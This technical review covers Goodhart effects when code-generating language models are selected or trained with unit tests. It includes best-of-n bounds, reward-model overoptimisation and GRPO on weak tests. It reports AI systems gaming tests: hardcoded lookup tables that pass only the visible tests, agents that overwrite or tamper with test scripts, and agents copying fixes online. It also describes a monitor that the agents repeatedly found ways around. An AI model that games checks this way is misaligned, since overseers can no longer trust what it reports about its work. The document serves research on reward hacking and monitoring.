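In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. When the proxy is a test score, this effect is called the winner's curse, whether the noise comes from luck or from blind spots in the tests.

Regressional errors inflate the winner's score but don't normally make heavier selection harmful. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, a fixed share of the winner's lead comes from quality (28% in the earlier example with 16 programs), so a higher score still means a better program on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule gives how much to lower each score. But if every score is equally noisy, this correction improves the quality estimates without changing the ranking.

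Repeated selection can lower quality even when the measurement error is unbiased. Hu and Tang prove this for a system that keeps revising one program or instruction, assuming that every proposed revision is equally harmful and that each round uses fresh tests. Suppose each round offers four revisions, each worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the measurement error, with independent errors. Each has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement, so the system adopts a harmful revision in about half of all rounds. If the standard deviation is 3 points, true quality falls by 1.5 points per round on average, even though every accepted revision looks like an improvement. Quality fell this way in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, but their preregistered runs did not replicate the result.

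### Extremal: programs unlike the usual ones

The extremal form occurs when selection reaches unusual cases in which the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds above those it was designed for. For HumanEval/30, the task of returning the positive numbers in a list, the unusual case could be a program that stores the tested outputs in a table:

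```
answers = {(-1, 2, -4, 5, 6): [2, 5, 6], ...}
return answers.get(tuple(l), [])
```

This program passes every visible test if the dots are replaced with an entry for each one. On any other input it returns an empty list, which is right only if the input has no positive numbers. For programs that people normally write, passing a dozen varied tests is good evidence of correctness because the easiest way to pass is to follow the general rule, but for table programs like this one it is no evidence.

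Selection alone can produce this form, but only if the generator sometimes writes such programs, and the rarer they are, the more selection it takes. GenProg's deletion patches were also unlike anything a competent programmer would submit, yet they made up most of its passing patches without extreme selection, because GenProg made deletions easily and could rarely write the right fix. A language model that has not seen the tests would hardly ever write the table program, because it would have to guess the test inputs.

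### The limit on what sampling can do

Best-of-n can submit a program only if the generator writes it at least once in n attempts. If the generator writes it with probability π each time, independently, then

P(submitted) ≤ 1 − (1 − π)^n ≤ nπ

Best-of-n therefore makes any particular program at most n times as likely to be submitted as it would be with a single sample, whatever the scoring rule. If the table program has a probability of one in a million, a system with n = 100 submits it at most once in 10,000 tasks on average. With 10,000 candidates, the limit rises to once in 100 tasks. With a million, the limit is once per task, which is no useful guarantee.

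The same bound holds for a whole class of programs if π is their total probability. That matters because there are many ways to write a table. If all table programs together had a probability of one in a thousand, 100 candidates would include at least one about 10% of the time.

A matching bound covers the overall change in what the system submits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over submitted programs, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each has become. For best-of-n,

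KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Selecting the highest-scoring of n candidates makes a program that scores higher than a fraction u of the generator's output n·u^(n−1) times as likely, because it is selected only if the other n − 1 candidates score lower. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected programs gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. This is less than log n because only a program with the highest possible score becomes the full n times as likely.

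Using natural logarithms, the bound is 1.4 for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 12.8 for a million. Researchers often treat the formula as exact, but it is exact only if candidates never tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper limit. The gap between this limit and the true value is large for tests, because many candidates tie at full marks.

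Both bounds are relative to the generator that produced the candidates, so they guarantee nothing if someone changes the generator, as can happen in the causal and adversarial forms of Goodhart's law.

### Causal and adversarial: changing what passing means

Suppose a developer puts the visible tests, with their expected outputs, into the model's prompt. Before this change, a program usually passed because the model had solved the task. Now it may pass because the model copied the answers, so passing is weaker evidence of correctness. This is a causal Goodhart effect, since the developer's intervention changed the relationship between passing and correctness. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains students in test-taking skills, and the students' scores on one test then predict their scores on another less well. A more direct intervention is to edit the test script so that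 it always reports success.

Neither case results from selection alone. But a fixed generator might happen to write a program that ends the test script early with a success code. If best-of-n then submitted that program, this would be an extremal case in Manheim and Garrabrant's categories, because selection found an unusual candidate without anyone intervening.

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the adversarial form with a story from colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A programming equivalent is a contestant who works out which inputs the judges use and writes code that handles only those. The adversarial form requires a generator that responds to the tests. Independent samples from a fixed model don't meet this requirement, because the model's chance of writing each program doesn't depend on the tests. Training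 on test results can make a generator respond to them, and it can raise the chance of a table program by more than a factor of n.

A model may already have learned to exploit tests during earlier training. Selecting among n samples can then make an exploit up to n times as likely to be submitted as it would be with a single sample, even though sampling didn't create the adversarial behaviour.

### Learned scores that rise and then fall

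The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in language models concern learned scores rather than tests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which score an answer by how much people are likely to prefer it. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. Finally, they chose the answer with the highest proxy score out of n answers and checked its gold score.

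The gold score first rose with n, then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score fitted the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this form using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Because the divergence grows only as log n, the fall can take many more candidates than the rise. On this formula, a score that peaked at 10 candidates would return to its starting level at about 740, and one that peaked at 1,000 would return at about 50 billion.

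Gao and colleagues interpreted this result using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. If only the regressional form were present, with independent and normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. They therefore attributed the fall mainly to the extremal form. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher, and strong selection then produces answers that are far too long. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less under heavy selection. They did not expect the adversarial form, because the models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

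These were GPT-3 models, and the gold model only stood in for human judgement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It cites later work that found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It also cites studies in which combining several reward models, or scoring cautiously, reduced the damage.

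Their main revision concerns the amount of training data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted divergence. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. It levels off where the 2022 curve falls, because it describes how much gain the data can support. Their theory also gives a ceiling on the gain that stops rising once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. For best-of-n, this means that drawing many times more candidates than there are relevant comparisons can't raise the ceiling.

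### Why a pass/fail test gives a plateau

A learned score usually has no maximum that many candidates reach, so a larger sample nearly always contains a higher-scoring answer, which may be of a different kind. With a pass/fail test, all passing candidates tie. If a system chooses among them at random, then once one candidate has passed, sampling more does not change the chance that its choice is wrong on a given task.

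In the earlier two-type model, about 35% of candidates for a hard task pass. Even with unlimited attempts, each passing program becomes at most 1/0.3475, or about 2.9, times as likely as it was before selection. The KL divergence therefore levels off at log 2.9, about 1.06, while the formula for best-of-n without ties already gives 3.6 for 100 candidates.

A second criterion can remove the plateau. Suppose 10% of candidates are correct, one in a million is the table program, and the rest fail the tests. Suppose also that the table program always runs faster than the correct ones. One system chooses at random among the passing programs, and another submits the fastest passing program. The table gives each system's chance of submitting the table program.

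| Candidates | Random passing program | Fastest passing program | Upper limit, nπ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 100% |

The tests are equally good in both systems. Speed was a reasonable way to choose among correct programs, but selecting heavily for speed picks out the one program that is fast because it doesn't do the task.

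Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) also derive the plateau, using a different method, in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*. They limit how much more likely selection can make an answer than it was under the generator. As they relax this limit, the shortfall from the best achievable accuracy first grows, then may shrink if the verifier is accurate enough, and finally stays constant. For a system that accepts the first passing answer, the final shortfall depends on the generator's accuracy and on how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers. On the hard task, their formula gives a shortfall of 63%, the same as the wrong share calculated earlier.

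Accuracy doesn't always decline when a learned score selects among more candidates. Dorner and colleagues proved that adding candidates never hurts if a higher score is always at least as strong evidence of correctness as a lower one. But a score that works well on one task may do poorly on another. Iyengar chose the top answer using Weaver, a score that combines several imperfect verifiers. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, this gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of science questions, Weaver reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from selection with a single judge call.

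Scoring programs by tests does not guarantee a plateau either. The number of tests passed can take several values, and the earlier example with a wrong expected answer shows that success can decline when most of the programs with the highest score are wrong.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a different reason why strong selection may fail. The proxy is U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential. If X is heavy-tailed, a very high U is most likely due to a huge error, so it is weak evidence of a high V.

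Suppose 10% of answers are correct, and each answer's score is a random error, plus one point if the answer is correct. The error either has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or follows a power law in which the probability of exceeding x is 1/x² for x ≥ 1. The table gives the share of accepted answers that are correct.

| Score required | Normal error | Power-law error |
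|---|---|---|
| More than 2 | 44% | 31% |
| More than 3 | 65% | 20% |
| More than 5 | 92% | 15% |
| More than 10 | 99.9% | 12% |

A stricter threshold keeps improving the selection if errors are normal, but if they follow a power law, it makes the share of correct answers fall back towards the 10% expected from random choice. Kwa and colleagues prove that this happens in general if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart, although in this model the selected answers are no worse than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a stronger effect when power-law errors have thicker tails than the goal, with proxy and goal negatively correlated among the highest proxy values.

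Kwa and colleagues also show that a limit on KL divergence may not prevent this failure. Suppose an answer has a reward of 1,000, and a system raises its probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. The average reward rises by about 1, but the divergence is only about 0.006. If the tail is heavy enough, an even rarer answer always gives more reward for less divergence, even if it has no more true value.

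This argument doesn't apply to a reward between 0 and 1. The share of tests passed cannot differ from the true pass rate by more than 1, so the error has no tail of ever larger values, and a threshold above 1 accepts nothing. Pinsker's inequality also limits the rise in average reward to √(KL/2), which is about 0.05 for a KL divergence of 0.006. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But a bounded reward doesn't make selection reliable. The table program scores 1 with a true pass rate near 0, which is about the largest error possible, even without a heavy tail. The argument could apply if a system rewarded something without a natural maximum, such as how many times faster a program runs, because a program that skips the work could have an enormous score.

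Heavy tails may not explain the decline for learned scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, using random text, ordinary model output and a search for text with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though the search could not cover every possible text. They suspect that error and true value were not independent in the 2022 experiments, and that answers with large errors tended to be bad. Light tails are not enough to prevent a decline if the size of the error depends on quality. In one of their examples, only middling answers have measurement error, so the very highest scores all belong to middling answers whose errors happened to raise their scores.

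### Whether Goodhart's law explains the effect

Goodhart's law alone doesn't explain why heavier selection lets through wrong programs, because it covers mechanisms with different consequences. Regressional noise makes the winner's score too high, but the winner is usually still a better choice than a random candidate. The extremal form can make the winner worse as the number of candidates, n, grows, if the score favours unusual programs over correct ones. Putting tests in the prompt can raise the share of wrong programs even at n = 1. An explanation therefore has to name the mechanism and show that its conditions hold. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that people have stretched the term "Goodhart's law" until its meaning is perhaps ambiguous.

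Some wrong programs pass without any Goodhart effect. The `int` program in HumanEval/30 would pass even if it were the only candidate.

The change in the mix of tasks is harder to classify. In the two-type model, 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 62% of those that pass on the fourth. Over all tasks together, passing has become weaker evidence of correctness, which fits Manheim and Garrabrant's general definition. Yet on each task, the relationship between passing and correctness hasn't changed. The later programs don't have higher scores or stranger code, nobody has intervened, and the generator has not responded to the tests. One could stretch the extremal form to cover this, since difficulty affects both passing and correctness and late attempts come mostly from hard tasks. But that label could lead readers to look for unusual programs, when the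 programs that pass late on a hard task are of the same kind as those that pass early on it.

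## Reinforcement learning on unit-test rewards

Reinforcement learning changes the generator, so the n-fold limit on best-of-n sampling doesn't apply, and a kind of program that was rare at the start of training can be common by the end.

### One round of training

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat rewarding programs that pass tests as an established way to train for correct code. The tests they call hidden count as visible tests in this report.

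*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, into four steps.

1. The model writes a group of programs for one task.
2. The system runs each program on the tests and gives it a reward, for example 1 if it passes all of them and 0 if it doesn't.
3. From each reward, the system subtracts the group's average reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the program's advantage.
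4. The system adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that programs with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The next round uses the adjusted model. If two programs in a group of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group does not change the model. The reward depends only on whether a program passes the tests, so on HumanEval/30 the program with the needless `int` gets the same advantage as the correct line.

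The same verifier error rate may do different amounts of damage in training and in selection. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) points out that training averages noisy rewards over a group and then takes a small step, whereas selection picks from the top of the ranking, where the candidates are closest together.

### The ideal optimum

In the ideal case, training doesn't raise every task's share of wrong programs among those that pass, even though it rewards passing instead of correctness.

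Many versions of this training include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose that training maximises, separately for each task,

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Let P₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes program y, and r(y) the program's reward. The best possible distribution is

P(y) = P₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

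where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the optimum because, for any other distribution, the objective falls short of its maximum by β times the KL divergence between that distribution and this one, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two match.

With a pass/fail reward, r(y) is 1 for every program that passes and 0 for every program that fails. Training therefore multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, e^(1/β)/Z. Since this factor is the same for overfit and correct programs, the share of passing programs that are wrong does not change on the task.

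The table shows the average result of one attempt per task, using this formula and the earlier model of easy and hard tasks.

| Penalty β | Programs that pass | Programs that are correct | Wrong share, easy tasks | Wrong share, hard tasks | Wrong share, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67% | 56% | 4% | 63% | 16% |
| 1 | 81% | 63% | 4% | 63% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 68% | 4% | 63% | 25% |
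| Close to 0 | 100% | 72% | 4% | 63% | 28% |

Across all tasks, the wrong share rises from 16% to 28% because hard tasks contribute more of the accepted programs, as they do under repeated sampling. As the penalty approaches zero, ideal training produces on the first attempt what accept/reject selection produces with unlimited attempts.

The wrong share can stay constant while the model writes many more wrong programs that pass the tests. Suppose the only passing program the model can write for a task is a table of the tested outputs, which it writes with a probability of one in a million. The wrong share is 100% before and after training, but the ideal optimum raises the table program's probability to about 2% with β = 0.1 and to 99.8% with β = 0.05. Real training would probably never reach that optimum, because it can only reinforce programs the model actually writes, and at 16 programs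 per round the model would need about 62,500 rounds on this task to write the table program once.

The equal factor also depends on equal rewards. If faster programs get a higher reward, a fast overfit program grows by a larger factor than a slow correct one. Chambon and colleagues simply added run time to the reward. Scores for programs that were both correct and fast rose by 15%, but the pass rate on correctness alone fell by 2% to 4%. The drop may not have come from overfit programs, but it shows that rewarding a second criterion can reduce correctness.

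### One set of weights for every task

A language model uses the same weights for every task, so a habit that earns rewards on one task can spread to the others. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats each task separately.

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task passes 13% of the time. A shortcut passes on the fifth of hard tasks that have weak tests and fails on the rest, so its average reward is 0.20, compared with 0.13 for honest attempts. If the model can't tell which tasks have weak tests, training favours the shortcut on all the hard tasks, including those where it always fails and an honest attempt sometimes passes. On easy tasks, where honest attempts pass 87% of the time, training would favour honest attempts over the same shortcut.

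*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a habit took over in this way. The model was trained on arithmetic tasks with a checker that also accepted wrong answers if they had a particular feature. When that feature was the word "python", true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the checker accepted such wrong answers only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit the flaw. The damage depended on how much the feature raised the reward, multiplied by how often the model used it at the start of training.

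Such habits also arise with checkers that nobody has rigged. In a study by Helff that the survey covers, models had to infer a logical rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether their rule gave the right label for each example. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels after training instead of stating a rule. The table program for HumanEval/30 does nearly the same thing. The reward and the true quality began to diverge around step 250 of training.

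Runs of the same experiment can differ widely. Khalifa's study, also in the survey, let a model overwrite the tests that scored it. Two of six runs learned this exploit when the model had first seen examples of it, and two of eight learned it with reinforcement learning alone. In the runs that learned it, up to 80% to 90% of attempts used the exploit.

### Training without a penalty

Some training methods omit the penalty. For instance, the objective in the CodeContests+ experiment described below limits the size of each update but does not penalize distance from the starting model.

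Rad and colleagues analyse what GRPO does without one. In their model, if the verifier is better than chance, wrong programs eventually disappear, and the correct program that was most likely at the start ends up with all the probability. It gains on the other correct programs because the language model samples it more often, so training reinforces it more often.

That result concerns programs the verifier scores equally, so it should carry over to all programs that pass a fixed test suite, correct or not. If a model initially writes the `int` program 30% of the time and the correct line 20% of the time, wrong programs make up 60% of the passing programs at first, and their share moves towards 100%. If the two probabilities are swapped, the share starts at 40% and moves towards zero. A real run would normally stop long before either extreme, but without a penalty, nothing keeps the ratio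 of overfit to correct programs from changing.

The claim that wrong programs disappear needs more care. Rad and colleagues assume that the verifier errs at random, so that a given wrong program passes on some runs and fails on others. The direction of learning then depends only on

J = t − f

where t and f are, as before, the chances that a correct and a wrong candidate pass. If J is positive, correct programs earn more on average and errors mainly slow the training down. If J is zero, nothing improves, and if it is negative, wrong programs take over. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python while corrupting some of the test results, and accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J. The balance of errors mattered too. Gupta and Joshi give the scores at J = 0.3 as 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false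 acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

A fixed test suite passes the same wrong programs every time. In the two-type model, these are a quarter of all wrong programs, so f is 25% and J is 0.75, the same values as when every wrong program passes a quarter of the time at random. Under random errors, each wrong program gets an average reward of 0.25 and loses out to correct programs, which get 1. Under a fixed suite, an overfit program gets 1 in every round, so it has no disadvantage against correct programs.

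So experiments with random errors give little reassurance about weak tests, even when the results look good. Lv trained a model with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, and it still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without errors, although a different model collapsed at 30%. Gupta and Joshi report that *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by at most 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7.

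*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that some of the reassuring results arose because labels meant to be wrong included correct ones. Its experiments concern repeatable errors, though in reference answers rather than unit tests. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the whole literature that a model's ability to exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

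### Rare passes get larger updates

GRPO measures each program against others for the same task, so a pass counts for more when few programs pass. In a large group with pass rate s, the advantage of each passing program is

(1 − s) / √(s(1 − s)) = √((1 − s)/s)

The table gives the results for the two-type model.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 58% | 42% |
| Pass rate | 0.90 | 0.35 |
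| Wrong share | 3.6% | 62.6% |
| Advantage of a passing program | 0.33 | 1.37 |
| Share of all passes | 78% | 22% |
| Share of the positive update weight | 46% | 54% |

Each pass on a hard task has about four times the weight of a pass on an easy task. Wrong programs make up 16% of all passes but receive about 35% of the positive update weight.

Subtracting the group average causes this effect, and dividing by the standard deviation reduces it. If every pass counted as 1, wrong programs would receive 16% of the weight. Subtracting the average without dividing, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does, would raise their share to 42%.

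Another common step, discarding groups in which every program has the same reward because they have no effect on the model, shifts the balance further towards hard tasks. With groups of eight, this removes 44% of the groups for easy tasks but only 3% of those for hard ones, so hard tasks grow from 42% of the groups to 56%. As training makes the easy tasks easier, more of their groups are discarded. In the other direction, Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that group comparisons tend to underestimate the advantage on hard tasks and overestimate it on easy ones.

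The two-type model assumes that passing programs are wrong much more often on hard tasks. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote for contest problems. The paper compared official verdicts with those from two sets of tests, one from TACO, a dataset whose test inputs a language model wrote directly, and the other its own stronger set, HardTests.

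| Problem difficulty | Wrong share with TACO tests | Wrong share with HardTests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 4% | 5% |
| 2 | 24% | 5% |
| 3 | 46% | 29% |
| 4 and above | 82% | 44% |

Of the wrong programs from the three language models in the study, 30% gave the right answers but failed because they ran too slowly.

The larger weight on rare passes matters because the tasks share model parameters, so a habit learned from an overfit program on a hard task influences the model more than its frequency among the passes would suggest. Within a single task, the larger weight does not by itself raise the share of wrong programs among the passes, because correct and overfit programs in the same group have the same advantage. Training also pushes strongly in the other direction, since the negative weight in each group is as large as the positive weight, and if correct programs always pass, all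 of the negative weight falls on wrong programs. Training therefore still discourages wrong programs as a whole, while reinforcing the ones that pass.

### The same model trained on weak and strong tests

The most direct evidence would come from training the same model twice on the same tasks, changing only the tests. He et al. did this with Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems that appear in both TACO and HardTests, then measured performance on 105 separate problems from LiveCodeBench.

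| Qwen3-4B | Correct on one attempt | Solution coverage with ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Training with the stronger tests gave a better model, while training with the weaker tests left it slightly worse than before on a single attempt. The difference in coverage is more convincing than the 2.5-point difference on one attempt, which is only two or three problems out of 105 and comes from a single training run with each set of tests.

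The weaker TACO tests also rejected 21% of the correct programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, compared with 8% for HardTests. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong programs.

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the tests of the CodeContests dataset and checked both the old and new tests against 1.72 million submissions to programming contests. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems examined, the old tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions. Only 67.1% of the old generated tests met their problem's input constraints. When a problem's tests reject nearly every program, right or wrong, the model can learn almost nothing from it.

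They trained a 32-billion-parameter model with each set of tests and compared the results on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025. The new tests raised accuracy from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. The paper calls the benefit considerable, but the gains are modest, and fixing tests that rejected correct programs may account for most of them.

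*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on several sets of tests, including its own. It used a finer-grained reward with its own set than with the others, so a better score from training on that set could be due to the tests, the reward, or both.

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a near-null result from Zhang's study, which trained a model with unit tests that accepted some wrong programs. These tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20. The tests probably accepted fewer wrong programs than it first appeared. The original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of the base model's programs that extended tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of the apparent false acceptances in that study were wrong programs.

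Even so, the result fits the equal-factor argument better than the idea that training on weak tests always leads a model to exploit them. A model can be rewarded for wrong programs it would have written anyway without getting worse at new problems. The result also calls for caution in reading the other experiments, because accuracy on new problems can stay level while the reward increasingly overstates the quality of the programs that pass. The theory is about the wrong share on the training tasks, and none of these comparisons tracks that share from the start of training to the end.

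### The Qwen Team's coding agents

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) studied agents that repair real software. An agent is a language model that can run commands, read files and edit code over many steps. The team made the tasks from changes that developers had merged on GitHub, and rewarded an agent when its repair passed the tests.

They distinguish two ways in which a bad attempt can earn a reward. A passive false positive occurs when the tests are too weak to catch an ordinary mistake. In active reward hacking, the agent exploits information or access it was not supposed to use, for example by finding the developers' own fix online. The `int` program is a passive false positive. Better test coverage would catch it, but a copied fix can pass any set of tests because it may well be correct.

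To limit hacking, the team restricted what agents could access and used a monitor to examine the steps behind each repair. Training penalised attempts the monitor flagged, and the team updated the monitor as agents found new shortcuts. They then tested a model trained with the monitor and one trained without it on three versions of SWE-bench. The table gives the averages, and its last two rows follow from the first two.

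| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, not flagged ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, flagged ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Flagged portion of all passes | 42% | 1% |

Training with the monitor lowered the total pass rate by nearly 8 points but raised the clean pass rate by 20. Anyone looking only at test results would have preferred the model trained without it. The unmonitored model's pass rate stayed high during training, but a growing fraction of its successes relied on shortcuts, and its clean pass rate dropped sharply late in training. Best-of-n sampling can't produce this kind of change over time because the model is fixed.

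These figures do not measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, because a hacked pass may be a correct program that the agent copied, and a clean pass may be an overfit program that it wrote without hacking the tests. The second column would also be too favorable if the model had learned shortcuts that the monitor missed, since the same monitor shaped the training and decided which passes were clean, with no independent check from hidden tests.

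The team also reviewed attempts on the training tasks and found that 30% showed signs of overfitting to visible tests. These attempts passed 51.62% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts, which seems at first to contradict the idea that training rewards overfitting. Attempts that tampered with the testing software passed even less often, at 41.47%. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.34% of the time, but they made up only 4.32% of the total.

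The team had already closed off several known shortcuts, which may explain part of this. Agents may also overfit mainly when they are stuck on a hard task. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it reinforces overfitting when overfitting attempts pass more often than other attempts at that task. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 90% pass rate and no overfitting. On the other half, 60% of attempts overfit and pass 52% of the time, while the rest pass 15% of the time. Overfitting attempts then pass less often than the overall average of 64%, but on the hard tasks they pass more than three times as often as the others, so training would strongly reinforce them. The team's averages are not enough to distinguish this case from one in which overfitting doesn't help attempts pass.

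In a separate experiment, the Qwen Team removed training tasks that had unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions. A model trained on the remaining tasks did better than one trained on the unfiltered tasks on two versions of SWE-bench, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. This is evidence that reliable rewards help, but unclear instructions and mismatched tests can lead to good repairs being rejected as well as bad ones being accepted.

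### Training on filtered samples

Fine-tuning a model on its own samples that pass the tests is a simpler way to train on test results. If the model perfectly learned to imitate all its passing programs for a task, it would multiply the probability of each by 1/s, where s is the pass rate. This is the same as the earlier ideal optimum with the penalty close to zero, so the share of passing programs that are wrong on that task would again stay the same.

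The rules for building the collection can still change the share of wrong programs in it. In the two-type model, 16% of the collection is wrong if the developer keeps every passing program from a fixed number of attempts per task. Keeping one passing program per task, with up to five attempts, raises this to 27%. Also restricting the collection to tasks on which at least one of the five attempts passed and at least one failed raises it to 40%, because that rule discards many easy tasks.

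He and colleagues used the last of these rules. They sampled five attempts per problem from Qwen3-4B and found 4,989 problems where at least one attempt passed the HardTests suite and at least one failed. They made three training sets from these problems, each with one attempt per problem, and fine-tuned the model on each set.

| Qwen3-4B | Correct on one attempt | Solution coverage with ten attempts |
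|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Fine-tuned on failing attempts | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Fine-tuned on random attempts | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuned on passing attempts | 36.0% | 60.0% |

Training on passing attempts worked better than training on failing or random ones. But every retrained version did worse than the original model when given a single attempt, and training on failing attempts worked slightly better than training on random ones, which suggests that differences of a point or two mean little on 105 problems.

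Stroebl and colleagues suggest that wrong programs in filtered data reduce the performance of models trained on it, and that the gains from this kind of training are likely to be limited without a stronger base model or a highly accurate verifier. They also suggest that models trained with feedback from imperfect tests may learn to exploit the tests' weaknesses. They infer these claims from their sampling results but don't test them. The experiment with Qwen3-4B doesn't show whether they are right, because all three of its training sets relied on the same strong tests. A direct experiment would filter the same attempts once with weak tests and once with strong ones, then train a copy of the model on each resulting set.

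## What lowers the wrong share, and what that shows about the cause

Remedies can help tell the causes apart. If wrong programs get through because the tests check too little, stricter tests should lower the wrong share even with one attempt per task. If the share rises because hard tasks enter the accepted set, declining to answer hard tasks should lower it even with the same tests. If luck decides which candidate scores highest, that candidate should score lower on new tests.

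### More tests

The best-known measurement of stricter tests comes from the 2023 paper *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, which presents EvalPlus, the method used to create HumanEval+. For each HumanEval task, ChatGPT used the reference solution to generate about 30 inputs likely to expose mistakes. A program then altered these inputs to produce up to 1,000 more, which raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1.

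The table shows results for four of the 26 models, each of which wrote one program per task. The last column follows from the other two.

| | Passed original tests | Passed extended tests | Share of passing programs that failed the extended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 13% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 12% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 6% |

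Each task had only one program, so selection among candidates can't explain why wrong programs passed. The original tests were too weak on their own, weak enough that Phind-CodeLlama scored below ChatGPT even though Phind-CodeLlama was better. ChatGPT's program for HumanEval/58, which asks for the sorted common elements of two lists, is typical. It sorts the elements but then puts them in a Python set, which doesn't keep their order. On the original inputs they came out sorted anyway, so the program passed.

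Which tests a suite contains matters more than how many. EvalPlus also picked out small sets of tests to add to the original ones, using several criteria. These are GPT-4's results:

| Tests | Average per task | GPT-4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Chosen to run every branch of the code that the full suite runs | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Chosen to catch bugs inserted on purpose | 11.4 | 82.9% |
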